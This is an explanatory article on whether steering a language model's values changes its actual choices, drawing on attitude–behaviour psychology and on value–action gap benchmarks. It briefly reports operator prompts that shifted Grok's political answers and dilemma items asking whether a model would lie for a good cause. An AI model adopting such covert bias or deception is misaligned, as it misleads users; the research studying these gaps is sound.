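# Do a Steered Model's Choices Follow Its Stated Values?

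## What would show that a model's values were steered?

A large language model is a computer program that generates text by repeatedly predicting which fragment is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok run on such models. Training leaves these models favouring some values over others. *Model vs. User* (Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues, 2026) tested three openly available models in conversations about conflicts of values. All three favoured personal independence over security before anyone had told them what to favour.

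Developers and users often want different leanings. A bank may want an assistant that puts security first, and a newspaper may want one that doesn't take political sides. Steering is any deliberate attempt to move a model toward a specified value or viewpoint by prompting it, training it or changing its internal workings. The assigned value is the one the person steering the model wants it to have.

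Much of the research uses a list of values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. In his theory, values are broad goals, such as security, achievement or benevolence, that guide a person across situations. He arranges them in a circle, with compatible values such as benevolence and universalism (concern for all people and for nature) next to each other and conflicting values such as self-direction and conformity on opposite sides. Researchers usually check whether steering worked by giving the model a questionnaire built on this theory or on a political scale. But "the model was steered" can mean several things, and a questionnaire directly tests only one of them.

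### Methods of steering

Steering a model with written instructions takes the fewest resources. A system prompt is text that a chatbot's operator places before the conversation, usually out of the user's sight. In July 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that Grok's system prompt now included an instruction to assume that some media information is biased, and that users were complaining that Grok had shifted to the political right. A persona prompt gives the model a character, identity or trait to adopt. *Do LLMs have Consistent Values?* (Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues, 2024) tested several kinds of persona prompt. Some gave an age, gender, occupation and hobby, some gave only a title and surname, and some named a value directly, using the words "Answer as a person that is" followed by a phrase such as "obeying all rules and laws".

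Survey fine-tuning changes the model itself by training it further on questionnaire items paired with the ratings the developer wants. In *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025) wrote 594 statements expressing Schwartz's values and wrapped them in paraphrased questions to make 16,000 training examples, none of which included a decision. The model had to answer each question with a single number from 1 to 6. To weaken achievement, for example, they set the right answer to every achievement statement to 1 and kept the original model's answers for the other nine values.

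In preference training, the developer marks the better one in each pair of replies and adjusts the model to make replies of that kind more likely. Reinforcement learning from human feedback does this through a separate scoring model trained on people's choices, while Direct Preference Optimization uses the pairs directly. Nie and colleagues compared their own method with Direct Preference Optimization. They had a language model write an opposing counterpart to each survey statement, and for the value they wanted to weaken, they marked the counterpart as the better reply.

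Activation steering leaves the trained model alone and interferes while it runs. As the model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, the activations. In the most common version, Contrastive Activation Addition, a researcher records the activations at one layer for texts that express one value and for texts that express its opposite, averages each set and subtracts one average from the other. The result is a direction, *a*. While the model generates text, the researcher adds a multiple of that direction to the activations *h* at the same layer:

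*h′ = h + αa*

The size of α sets the strength of the push, and its sign determines which of the two values the push favours. A large α damages the model's prose, so Liscio and colleagues used the smallest one that had a clear effect.

Steering toward one value may also change others. In *Steering Geometry*, Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026) built about 26,000 contrasting examples for 20 values and compared several ways of finding the steering direction. Where the directions reproduced Schwartz's circle fairly well, steering toward one value also raised compatible values and lowered opposing ones. Other methods steered the target value about as well, although their directions had almost no relation to the circle. Success on the target value therefore doesn't show which other values changed.

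Anyone can write a prompt, but fine-tuning and activation steering require access to the model's weights or internals, which many users don't have (Miehling, Desmond and colleagues, 2024, *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models*).

### The usual check

Schwartz's revised Portrait Values Questionnaire has 57 items, three for each of 19 narrowly defined values. Each item describes a person in one sentence, for example someone to whom it is important "to take care of people he/she is close to". The respondent rates how similar they are to that person, from 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me). Researchers average the three ratings for each value and then usually subtract the respondent's average over all the items, because the relative priority of values matters more than the raw ratings. *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction*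 (Schwartz, 2021) explains that behaviour and attitudes depend on trade-offs between the values that favour them and the values that work against them. If a model has only become more likely to answer 5 or 6 to every item, its raw score for benevolence rises, but the priority it gives benevolence over other values does not.

The Political Compass Test is the common instrument for measuring politics. It has 62 propositions on subjects from the economy to religion, each with four possible answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and it gives scores on two axes, economic left to right and libertarian to authoritarian. Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, steered activations in five languages and judged the result by the change in scores on this test. An unchanged score is also hard to interpret. *A Detailed Factor Analysis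 for the Political Compass Test* (2025) reports fine-tuning on eight sets of texts and finds no significant difference in scores between the political and non-political sets. Fine-tuning on political texts may not change a model's politics, or the test may fail to detect the change.

Both instruments yield a stated measure, which is what a model answers when asked about its values, opinions or preferences. The European Social Survey (2023) asks people about their values on the ground that values help to explain and predict attitudes, opinions and actions. But even in people, attitudes predict behaviour best when researchers measure both at the same level of specificity, which psychologists call the compatibility principle. We need separate evidence that a model's stated values predict what it does.

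A measure of stated values is still one when its material is realistic. The items in *Value Portrait* (2025) come partly from real messages to chatbots, each paired with a reply. The model under test rates how similar the reply is to its "own thoughts" instead of writing the reply itself.

### Four claims

Someone who reports that steering worked may mean that the model now describes itself, writes, advises, or acts differently. The last three concern downstream choices, which are the choices a model makes when someone gives it a task instead of asking about its values.

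There is plenty of evidence that steering changes how models describe themselves. *Don't Ask* (2026) reports that activation steering moved models' numerical self-ratings, on concepts such as wellbeing, in the expected direction in 25 of 32 combinations of model and concept. The New York Times put 41 political questions to Grok, a commercial chatbot, under the various system prompts that its developer, xAI, had used over time, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. By July 11, 2025, answers to more than half the questions had moved right and answers to about a third had moved left, according to the newspaper's account as relayed in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). A version for businesses, without those prompts, answered much more neutrally. This is fairly good evidence that the prompts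 changed the opinions Grok gives when asked, but the test did not cover how Grok would summarise a budget or draft a speech.

An answer in free prose can still be a self-description. Miehling and colleagues gave models a short list of principles and asked them, yes or no, whether they would say various statements. They also asked some of the questions in open form. One Llama model, whose prompt included principles such as ignoring other people's needs, was asked whether it often starts arguments and replied that it loves "to stir the pot". The question didn't put the model in a situation where it could start or avoid an argument. The researchers acknowledge that yes-or-no answers may only approximate how a model behaves.

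To show that a model writes differently, someone has to examine text that it produced for another purpose. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) comes closer. It had ten models answer 500 queries, first plainly and then with a prompt that asked them to value or reject something slightly or strongly, and compared how strongly the two replies expressed the value. *VISTA* (Xu, Adams and colleagues, 2026) used people's survey answers to steer a model toward each person's outlook. A second model then read the resulting free-text opinions and decided which side each one took. Agreement with the person's own survey answer was 1.2 percentage points higher than for a control that used no information about the individual, a small but statistically significant gain.

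Requests for advice test how a model applies its values to someone else's situation. Nie and colleagues used posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. In one, the writer has just got out of debt and refuses a struggling friend a large loan. A model that gives security less weight should be more likely to judge the refusal wrong. The post never mentions security as a value, so the model has to connect the value to the case itself, whereas a questionnaire item makes that connection for it.

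Action goes further because the output has real effects, such as transferring money, deleting a file or sending a message. Researchers mostly use stand-ins, such as text-based games in which the model picks the next move, or a choice between two described actions. But choosing a described action is different from taking it, and a model that picks the generous option from a list may behave differently when it can use a payment tool.

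### Agreement and change

A value–action gap is easy to confuse with transfer. The gap is a mismatch, at one moment, between a model's stated values and its downstream choices. *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (Shen, Clark and Mitra, 2025) took the term from environmental and social psychology and applied it to models by measuring stated values and chosen actions in separate tasks. Transfer is the degree to which a change that steering causes in stated values is matched by a change in downstream choices. Measuring transfer therefore requires measuring stated values and choices both before and after steering, while one measurement of each is enough to identify a gap.

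Steering can transfer from a model's ratings to its choices without making the two agree, and they can agree without any transfer. Suppose a model rates generosity very highly but gives away little. If steering raises the rating slightly and the giving by a comparable amount, transfer is complete, but the gap between them is as wide as before. Another model might rate generosity low but give freely. If steering raises the rating to match the giving and leaves the giving unchanged, someone who tested the model only after steering would find its answers and choices in agreement. They might well credit steering for the choices, though it had changed only the answers. Nie and colleagues found a real case of failed transfer when they lowered three models' ratings of conformity and the models' verdicts on the Reddit posts did not shift accordingly.

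### An invented example

In a hypothetical example, a developer steers a model toward benevolence and gives it the Portrait Values Questionnaire before and after steering. In separate conversations, the model receives $100 and decides how much to give to a stranger. The developer also gives the unsteered model the same task with a direct order to be generous.

| | Before steering | After steering | Yardstick | Share of the possible or ordered rise |
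|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence rating | 4.0 | 5.5 | 6.0, the end of the scale | 1.5 / 2.0 = 75% |
| Gift from $100 | $40 | $42 | $70, under the direct order | 2 / 30 ≈ 7% |

The 75% shows that steering changed the model's answers, raising them most of the distance they could rise. It does not show that benevolence now outranks other values, since every other rating may have risen too. The figure also depends on what the rise is divided by. Miehling and colleagues divide movement by the distance between the two extremes, and by that method a rise of 1.5 on a scale five points long is 30%.

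The direct order serves as a positive control, a condition that shows whether the task can register a change at all. Without it, the 7% would mean little, because some models might hand over about $40 whatever anyone told them. Here the order raised the amount by $30, so the task could register a change, while steering raised it by only $2. Had the order raised the amount only to $43, the same $2 would have been two thirds of the achievable rise, and we would suspect that the task was limiting the change.

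The 7% also doesn't show that the steering failed to install benevolence. The two dollars may be noise, and the developer would have to repeat the runs and report their spread to find out. The order names the behaviour that the task measures, whereas the steering names a broad value, so $70 is a useful comparison but a benevolent model need not reach it. The recipient is also a stranger, and benevolence in Schwartz's sense concerns people with whom one is in frequent contact. *Relationships between personal human values and social value orientation*, a study of human givers, added two items on kindness to people in general because the original two concern people close to the respondent. A model could act exactly as the questionnaire defines benevolence and treat a stranger no better than before, so a gift to a friend would be a fairer test.

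The 9% transfer rate obtained by dividing 7 by 75 has no clear meaning, because one percentage is relative to the end of a scale and the other to the effect of an order. Running the questionnaire under the direct order as well would be more informative. If the order also raised the rating to 5.5, two interventions with the same rating would differ by $28 in giving. Either result would leave the value–action gap unresolved, because nobody has a rule for what gift a rating of 5.5 implies.

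### What people steer models for

How much this matters depends on what the model is used for. When people ask a public chatbot for its opinions, a survey of those opinions comes close to testing the product. But most buyers care about what the model does. A firm that sets a cautious profile for a refund assistant cares which refunds it approves, and a person who fills in a survey to personalise a model wants help that suits them. Xu and colleagues, whose method personalises models from surveys, list "Surveys are not behavior" as a limitation and leave open whether the method steers well on concrete dilemmas.

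Tasks also last longer than a questionnaire, and the effects of steering may fade along the way. Liscio and colleagues followed steered models through ten turns of conversation with a simulated user who pressed for either the steered value or the opposing one. Effects that looked successful early often faded or reversed within a few turns. This evidence is indirect because they statistically estimated the models' values from their activations and did not score their advice. If the advice drifts in the same way, a questionnaire given before the task starts would not detect it.

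## What did psychology find when it compared attitudes with behaviour?

Psychologists once assumed that people's attitudes guide their behaviour, but they struggled for some thirty years to show it. They eventually found that much of the difficulty came from how they had paired their questions with the acts they observed. In this literature, an attitude is a favourable or unfavourable evaluation of something, such as a church, an ethnic group or giving blood. Schwartz's values are broader, but researchers measure both mainly by asking people about them.

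### A letter and a visit

In the early 1930s the sociologist Richard LaPiere travelled across the United States with a young Chinese couple and recorded whether hotels and restaurants served them. Prejudice against Asians was widespread, yet only one of 251 establishments turned the couple away. About six months later he wrote to the same places to ask whether they would "accept members of the Chinese race as guests". Of the 128 that replied, 118 said no.

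LaPiere's 1934 study became the standard example of people saying one thing and doing another, but its design cannot support much of a conclusion. Dillehay later pointed out that the person who answered the letter may not have been the person who served the couple. The letter asked about Chinese guests in general, while the staff met two particular people travelling with a white American. *The Influence of Attitudes on Behavior* (Ajzen, Fishbein and colleagues, 2021) argues that the letter measured an intention more than an attitude, because it asked what the business would do. Because nearly everyone refused by letter and nearly everyone gave service in person, the results can't show whether the more prejudiced owners were more likely to refuse.

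Dockery and Bedeian (1989), in *Attitudes versus actions*, argue that readers have misunderstood LaPiere. They say the discrepancy he found was between true attitudes, meaning tendencies to act, and what a questionnaire measures. Sechrest (2010), in *Not all attitudes are created equal*, quotes LaPiere's complaint that social attitudes were seldom more than "a verbal response to a symbolic situation". On this reading, his study is a warning about questionnaires, and it is relevant to steered models for the same reason.

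In 1937, Corey avoided the main flaw in LaPiere's study by measuring attitudes and behaviour in the same people. He measured college students' attitudes toward cheating, then let them mark their own tests. The correlation between their attitudes and their cheating was close to zero. (Correlations run from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relationship.) By the late 1960s researchers had published at least 45 studies of this kind. Wicker reviewed the evidence in 1969 and found that correlations between attitudes and behaviour rarely exceeded .30 and were often near zero. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that the other accounts for, so even a correlation of .30 leaves 91% of the variation in behaviour unexplained. Wicker doubted that people had stable underlying attitudes at all. Kelman objected that Wicker had relied on experiments and neglected surveys,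 where the evidence for consistency was much stronger.

Researchers suspected that people had given flattering answers, so they tried disguised questionnaires and bodily measures such as heart rate and sweating, which should be harder to fake. Few studies compared how well these methods and plain questionnaires predicted behaviour, and in those that did, the plain questionnaires predicted it better.

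### Matching the question to the act

Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein offered a more successful explanation. They described any behaviour by four elements: an action, its target, its context and its time. For example, a person might enrol (action) in a continuing education course (target) at the local college (context) next term (time). The compatibility principle requires measures of attitude and behaviour to specify the same elements at the same level of detail. The question "Do you approve of adult education?" specifies only a target, while "Would it be good or bad for you to enrol in a continuing education course at the local college next term?" specifies all four elements.

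Many early studies asked about a target and then measured an act only loosely connected to it. One study measured white participants' attitudes toward African Americans, then recorded whether they signed a petition for longer library hours after watching a Black or a white person sign it or refuse. Their decision presumably also depended on their views about library hours.

Ajzen and Fishbein's *Attitude-Behavior Relations* (1977) reviewed the research and found strong relations between attitudes and behaviour only where the two measures matched on at least the target and the action. Across the studies, the closeness of the match correlated .83 with the strength of the relation. However, Ajzen and Fishbein had proposed the matching principle themselves, and the studies differed in many other ways. Eight studies in Kraus's 1995 meta-analysis provide a better test because they varied the match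 and kept everything else the same. In those studies, attitudes toward the specific behaviour correlated .54 with it, while general attitudes correlated only .13.

Much of the supporting evidence has its own weakness, because the "behaviour" is often another questionnaire answer, and someone who wants to look consistent can adjust both answers. In a study of infant feeding, pregnant women's attitudes toward breastfeeding correlated .67 with their own later reports of how they fed their babies.

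### Adding up many acts

Researchers can also pair a broad attitude with an equally broad measure of behaviour. In 1974 Fishbein and Ajzen measured general attitudes toward religion and asked people which of 100 religious behaviours they performed. The attitudes predicted most single behaviours poorly, but they correlated between .61 and .71 with a measure that combined all 100. Seymour Epstein made a related argument about personality in 1979. He argued that the circumstances of the moment affect any single act, and that averaging over many occasions cancels much of their influence.

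The arithmetic behind this is simple. Suppose that an attitude has the same correlation *r* with each of *k* acts, and that any two of the acts have a correlation of *c* with each other. If every act counts equally, the attitude's correlation with the total is

*r*ₖ = *r*√*k* / √(1 + (*k* − 1)*c*)

With invented values of *r* = .20 and *c* = .10, the attitude correlates .20 with one act, .46 with the total of ten acts and .61 with the total of a hundred. Adding more acts after that raises the correlation very little, because with these values it cannot exceed .63.

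Ajzen and colleagues add that combining several behaviours does more than cancel noise. Discrimination against mentally ill people, for example, takes many forms, so a measure of it has to include several of them. Observing one form a hundred times gives a precise measure of only that form. They also describe a study in which Sivacek and Crano recorded what students did about a proposed compulsory exam. The students' attitudes correlated between .34 and .43 with signing a petition against it, volunteering to help the campaign and the hours of help they pledged. The correlation with the three combined was .60, so aggregation also helps when researchers record behaviour instead of relying on people's reports of it.

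Values are harder to match with acts because a value such as benevolence names no particular action, context or time. In 2003 Anat Bardi and Shalom Schwartz compared people's values with how often they behaved in ways that express each value, using ratings by partners or peers as well as self-reports. Stimulation and tradition were strongly related to the matching behaviours, while benevolence, security, conformity and achievement were only weakly related to theirs. Bardi and Schwartz suggested that social norms explain part of the difference. Most people help their friends whether or not benevolence is their highest priority, so knowing their priorities does little to predict who helps. A researcher who tests a benevolence score with an act that nearly everyone performs should also expect a weak relation.

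### From intention to behaviour

Ajzen's theory of planned behaviour explains a specific act mainly by the person's intention to perform it. That intention is shaped by the person's attitude toward performing the act, the social pressure they perceive (the subjective norm), and their belief about how able they are to do it (perceived behavioural control). Perceived control can also predict behaviour directly, since people who doubt that they can do something often face real obstacles.

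In Armitage and Conner's 2001 meta-analysis, intentions correlated .47 on average with behaviour. Other meta-analyses that Ajzen and colleagues cite found averages between .45 and .62. *Attitudes, intentions and behavior change* (Conner and Norman, 2025) reports average correlations from more recent work of .42 for intentions and .30 for attitudes, each based on more than 400 studies. Controlling for past behaviour reduced these to .22 and .14. So part of the correlation between intentions and behaviour comes from people intending to do what they already do.

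Intentions also predict behaviour better when they last until the moment of action. In one study, students stated twice, five weeks apart, how much they intended to study over the winter vacation. Intention correlated .58 with the studying they later reported among students whose intentions stayed fairly stable, and .08 among those whose intentions changed.

These later findings show a stronger relation than Wicker's review did, but asking people about their attitudes still can't replace observing their behaviour. *Attitudes and behavior*, a review, judged the relation strong enough to show that attitudes matter but too weak for answers to serve as "mechanical substitutes for behavioral measures". That judgment still holds, since a correlation of .47 accounts for only 22% of the variation in behaviour.

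### Easy words and hard acts

In 1963 the psychologist Donald Campbell questioned whether many of the supposed inconsistencies were real. He argued that words and acts may express the same underlying disposition, but that acts usually require a stronger one. Turning away a polite couple at a hotel desk is harder than refusing an imaginary guest by letter. The table applies his argument to three invented hotel owners, whose prejudice is scored from 0 to 10. An owner refuses guests by letter at a score of 3 or more, and in person at 8 or more.

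| Owner's prejudice | Refuses by letter (takes 3) | Refuses in person (takes 8) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No |
| 5 | Yes | No |
| 9 | Yes | Yes |

The second owner looks inconsistent but is only moderately prejudiced. On Campbell's account, only an owner who accepted the couple by letter and then refused them at the desk would be inconsistent. LaPiere's results fit the table if most of the hotel and restaurant owners he studied resembled the second owner.

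The same is true when an attitude changes. If an owner's prejudice rises from 1 to 5, their letters change but their conduct at the desk does not. Someone who looked only at the conduct would conclude that the prejudice had not changed, and someone who read only the letters would wrongly expect the conduct to change too.

The evidence for Campbell's explanation is mixed. Ajzen, Brown and Carvajal tested it in 2004 by asking people to contribute to a scholarship fund, in one case hypothetically and in the other with real money. If Campbell was right, those who agreed hypothetically and then declined to pay should have had only moderately favourable attitudes toward contributing. Their attitudes were just as favourable as those of people who agreed both times. Kaiser and colleagues had more success with 50 environmental behaviours, which they ordered by difficulty using what statisticians call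 a Rasch model. It places people and acts on one scale and makes the probability of an act depend on the distance between them:

*P*(act) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

Here θ is the strength of the person's disposition and δ is the difficulty of the act. When the two are equal, the probability is 50%. It rises to 88% when θ is two units higher than δ and falls to 12% when θ is two units lower. The table's sharp thresholds become gradual ones. Ajzen and colleagues find these results encouraging but consider the question open, and conclude that difficulty can't explain every case in which people fail to do what they said they would.

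### Experiments that changed intentions

*The Intention-Behavior Gap* points out that a variable such as intention may predict behaviour well in correlational studies, but this doesn't tell us how much behaviour will change when an experimenter changes that variable. In section 1's terms, a small value–action gap doesn't guarantee transfer.

The closest human counterparts to steering experiments are the 47 experiments that Webb and Sheeran (2006) reviewed in *Does changing behavioural intentions engender behavior change?* Each experiment randomly assigned people to a treatment or comparison group, significantly changed the treated group's intentions, and then measured behaviour. Webb and Sheeran expressed each change as *d*, the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individuals vary. On average, the treatments changed intentions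 by 0.66 and behaviour by 0.36.

Later meta-analyses, which Conner and Norman summarise, found the same pattern. Rhodes and Dickau covered only physical activity, McDermott and colleagues covered physical activity and healthy eating, and Sheeran and colleagues covered experiments that changed attitudes.

| What the treatments changed | Number | Change in intention or attitude (*d*) | Change in behaviour (*d*) |
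|---|---|---|---|
| Intentions, many kinds of behaviour | 47 experiments | 0.66 | 0.36 |
| Intentions, physical activity | 11 experiments | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Intentions, physical activity and healthy eating | 25 experiments | 0.64 | 0.41 |
| Attitudes | 87 interventions | 0.47 | 0.38 |

Behaviour changed less than the stated measure in every row of the table, though the shortfall varies considerably. The true shortfall may be somewhat smaller than the table suggests, because the reviews included only experiments that had changed what people said, and selecting for success tends to exaggerate how much their statements changed.

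The change in intentions probably doesn't explain the whole change in behaviour. Webb and Sheeran found 15 further experiments in which the treatments had failed to change intentions significantly. Intentions in those experiments rose by only 0.07, but behaviour still changed by 0.20. In the experiments where intentions did change significantly, the change in intentions was 0.59 larger, but the change in behaviour was only 0.16 larger. This comparison is crude, because the two sets of experiments may differ in other respects, but it suggests that treatments also affect behaviour in ways that the intention question doesn't measure, such as by increasing confidence. There is also evidence that treatments work partly through intentions, since the size of the change in intentions correlated .57 with the size of the change in behaviour across experiments.

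A steering method could likewise change a model's questionnaire answers and its choices by separate routes. Finding that both had changed would be a good result for that method, but it wouldn't guarantee that the questionnaire would predict choices under a different one.

### What carries over to language models

The compatibility principle carries over to models most easily, because it concerns the fit between two measurements. A broad benevolence score is a poor predictor of one gift to one stranger, whether a person or a model gives it. In both cases, researchers can address this by asking about the specific act or by testing many different acts that express the value.

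The human correlations aren't a benchmark for a steered model, because they mostly compare people with one another. A correlation of .47 means that people with stronger intentions tend to perform the act more, but a single model is only one respondent. Researchers could calculate correlations across several models, or across many prompts given to one model, but these would measure different things.

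A researcher can run the same model thousands of times, with and without steering, and compare the averages. This is a large advantage over psychologists, who cannot do that with a person. But a thousand runs of one task give a precise measure of only one act. Averaging them removes the randomness of individual runs and leaves whatever is peculiar to the task, so researchers still need a varied set of tasks.

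The effect sizes in the table above also don't transfer directly to models. In studies of people, *d* depends on how much individuals differ, while in repeated runs of one model it depends on how much the runs differ. The researcher partly controls that variation through temperature, a setting for how random the model's output is. Lowering the temperature can make *d* larger even when the average gift rises by the same two dollars. It is easier to interpret the change in dollars, compared with the change that a direct order produces, than to interpret *d*.

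Another difference is that people remember what they told an interviewer, whereas a model in a new session has no record of the questionnaire unless the product stores one. Psychologists have found that merely asking people about a behaviour can influence it. A researcher can avoid this effect in a model by measuring its values and choices in separate sessions. In a single conversation, the model still processes its earlier answers when it makes its choices. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) applied the theory of planned behaviour to models and found that separating the sessions removed the agreement between their answers and their behaviour on some tasks.

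Campbell's argument needs the most adjustment for models. Much of what makes an act hard for a person is what the person gives up by doing it, and a model that gives away $100 in a test has no less money afterwards. Real and hypothetical gifts may therefore differ much less for models than they did for the people in the scholarship experiment. Some choices are still harder to get from a model than others, perhaps because they conflict with its earlier training or with other instructions in the prompt. A researcher could order tasks by how often the unsteered model makes each choice, much as Kaiser and colleagues ordered environmental acts by difficulty.

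Campbell also assumed that a single disposition underlies both what people say and what they do. That is a reasonable starting point for people, who can lie but usually change their answers because they have changed their minds. Survey fine-tuning rewards a model for the ratings themselves, so it could change the ratings without changing whatever governs the model's advice. That is one possible reason Nie and colleagues could lower their models' conformity ratings without a matching change in the verdicts on the Reddit posts.

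## Do models choose as their stated values say?

To judge the effect of steering, we need to know how closely unsteered models' choices match their stated values. Several research groups have asked unsteered models about a value or principle and then, in a separate prompt, described a situation and offered two actions. They report sizeable gaps between stated values and choices, but the size depends heavily on how they score the answers and which answers they allow.

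### Values and actions in twelve countries

ValueActionLens, a test by Shen and colleagues, combines 12 countries with 11 topics, such as work, health and religion, to make 132 scenarios. For each scenario and each of 56 Schwartz values, a language model wrote one action expressing agreement with the value and one expressing disagreement, for a total of 14,784 actions (132 × 56 × 2).

Seven models then did two tasks. In the first, the model answers as someone from one of the countries, such as Nigeria or Germany, and rates each value from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". In the second, it sees the two actions and picks one. Nobody steered the models toward a value, although asking them to answer as someone from a country is a light persona prompt. Each task came in eight wordings, and the models usually gave the same answer to at least seven of them, so wording alone probably explains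 little of the mismatch.

One item concerns social power at work in India, where the test defines social power as "control over others, dominance". A model disagreed with this value but then picked the action of someone who makes decisions for their team, delegates tasks and holds everyone to a timeline. Shen and colleagues count this as a gap and warn that such a model might take important decisions away from people. But the action could also describe an ordinary manager, and someone who dislikes dominance could choose it without contradicting themselves. Annotators from nine of the countries checked 90 of the actions and judged that 88% accurately expressed agreement or disagreement with the relevant value. Some mismatches may therefore come from the items rather than the models.

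Shen and colleagues score the results in three ways. The alignment distance is the absolute difference between a model's rating and its choice, after they convert both to the same scale. The alignment ranking orders the 56 values by that distance, to show where the gap is widest. The alignment rate is an F1 score, which here works out as

*F*1 = 2*B* / (2*B* + *M*)

*B* is the number of cases in which the model rejects a value in both its rating and its choice, and *M* is the number of mismatches. Cases in which it endorses the value both times are not counted, although they are by far the most common. The table shows the effect on two of the models. Numbers marked "about" are estimates from the published F1 scores.

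| | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-3.5-turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Endorses the value and picks the matching action | about 5,510 | about 5,815 |
| Endorses the value but picks the opposing action | 415 | 36 |
| Rejects the value but picks the action expressing it | 729 | 1,385 |
| Rejects the value and picks the opposing action | about 740 | about 155 |
| Mismatches, out of 7,392 | 15% | 19% |
| F1 score | .564 | .179 |

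These two models have the highest and lowest F1 scores, yet their mismatch rates differ by only four percentage points. The mismatch rate is also misleading, because when a model endorses nearly everything, its choices will often match its statements by chance. Given how often GPT-4o-mini endorsed values and picked the actions expressing them, chance would produce a match in about 71% of cases, and its choices matched its statements in 85%. For GPT-3.5-turbo, the figures are about 78% and 81%. That model picked the action expressing the value almost every time, including in about 90% of the cases where it had rejected the value. Its statements were therefore almost useless for predicting its choices, while GPT-4o-mini's were moderately useful.

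The results also vary by country. GPT-4o-mini's F1 score was .67 for the United States and .47 for the Philippines. Its widest gap for the Philippines was on choosing one's own goals, where its gap for the United States was small.

### Matching the question to the choice

The social power item suggests that some of the gap comes from loose pairing, as the compatibility principle would predict. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Say One Thing and Do Another*, tried to pair the questions more tightly. Each of their 1,225 pairs has a "word" question about a belief and a "deed" question about a situation where only that belief should affect the choice. For example, a model says whether children should learn to compete or to co-operate, then chooses, as a summer camp counsellor, between a competitive obstacle course and team challenges. GPT-4 wrote the situations, and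 two graduate students reviewed them and rewrote about 15%.

Across 12 models, the share of choices that matched the model's stated values ranged from 49% to 76%, compared with 50% for random picking. The best model, GPT-4-Turbo, matched on 84% of the ethical values but only 67% of the others, such as wanting to make one's parents proud. Even when a stated value and a choice correspond closely, there is some room for interpretation. A model may say that making its parents proud has been a main goal in life and still turn down the prestigious job they dreamed of, because a main goal need not decide every choice.

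A score near .50 can also mean either that a model has almost no preference on the two questions or that its preferences often conflict. Xu and colleagues compared the probabilities that a model gave to the options in the two questions, on a scale where 1 means identical. Before its developer trained it for chat, Llama-2-7B scored .96 on this scale, even though its picks matched only half the time. It seems to have had almost no preference on either question, so its picks matched or differed by chance. After chat training, its picks still matched about half the time, but the probability score fell to .56. The chat model had stronger preferences, and they often differed between the two questions. Only the chat model's result is good evidence of a value–action gap.

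Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, used 23 general questions and several specific situations for each. They ran the prompts in separate sessions, put each general question in ten wordings and recorded how often the model favoured a principle. They then measured

*D* = |*P*(principle in the situations) − *P*(principle in general)|

Suppose a model endorses sacrificing one life to save five in nine wordings out of ten, but swerves a self-driving car to do so in only half the situations. Its deviation *D* is .4. The average deviation was .37 for GPT-4.1 and .36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. GPT-4.1's deviation ranged from .06 on one question to 1.00 on another, where its general answer and its choices were completely opposed.

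Some of these deviations can occur even when a model is consistent. One general question is whether people put physical attractiveness above financial success when they choose partners. In the matching situation, the model plays Peter, who chooses between a better-looking woman and a better-paid one. A model can answer that most people choose looks and still have Peter choose money. Another question is whether language models should avoid gender stereotypes about jobs. The model must then complete a sentence about a nurse with "she" or "he", with no neutral option.

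### Allowing "it depends"

In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) tested how much of the gap between models' stated values and their choices comes from forcing models to take sides. They used 3,000 dilemmas from AIRiskDilemmas, which Chiu and colleagues built in 2025 from 1,040 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a model would lie to save a sick child. Claude 3.5 Sonnet turned each question into ten detailed dilemmas, in which the model might be an AI system monitoring a clinical trial. Another model listed which values support each action, choosing from 16 based on principles that Anthropic and OpenAI have published.

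Every choice counts as a win for the values behind the chosen action and a loss for those behind the other. Exposing the lie may be a win for truthfulness and a loss for care. The wins and losses feed into Elo ratings, the system used to rate chess players, in which beating a strong opponent earns more than beating a weak one. The ratings put the 16 values in order. For the stated ranking, the model sees the values in pairs and says which should generally take priority. Spearman's correlation then compares the two rankings:

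*ρ* = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

Here *d* is the difference between a value's two ranks and *n* is 16.

Mahajan and colleagues ran this comparison on 24 models under three sets of rules. When the models had to take a side in both the general questions and the dilemmas, the correlations varied widely, and Llama-3.1-405B's was about .2. When the models could answer "equal" or "it depends" to the general questions only, correlations rose markedly, and Llama's reached about .7. At a correlation of .2, a value's two ranks typically differ by about six places out of 16, and at .7 they differ by three to four. When the models could answer neutrally in both parts, correlations for many of them fell to zero or below.

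The rise occurs because Mahajan and colleagues discard neutral answers, so the new stated ranking uses only the pairs on which a model took a side. Every model was neutral on at least 48% of the pairs, so Llama's .7 applies to its firm priorities rather than all of its comparisons. Still, the result shows that firm priorities can predict choices fairly well when a rough forced ranking does not. Similarly, psychologists found that stable intentions predicted studying far better than changeable ones.

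The fall in the third condition doesn't show that the models contradicted themselves. A model that answers "it depends" both in general and in a particular dilemma is consistent, but the method discards both answers and builds a ranking from the rest, which for some models was very little. A fairer summary would report how often a model stays neutral alongside how often its decisive answers agree.

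The other forced-choice results need the same caution. ValueActionLens has no midpoint on its rating scale, and it turns every rating into agreement or disagreement before calculating F1. A model that is close to neutral on a value can therefore be counted as agreeing with it in one task and disagreeing in the other. Whether a test should offer a neutral option depends on the product. It should include "it depends" for an assistant that can refer a hard case to a person, but not for one that must approve or refuse a refund.

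### Is picking an action another questionnaire?

A more basic objection is that these models only read two descriptions and named one, much as they would on a survey. On this view, a mismatch means only that a model answers a general question differently from a specific one. That is still worth knowing, but it doesn't show that the model acts differently from what it says.

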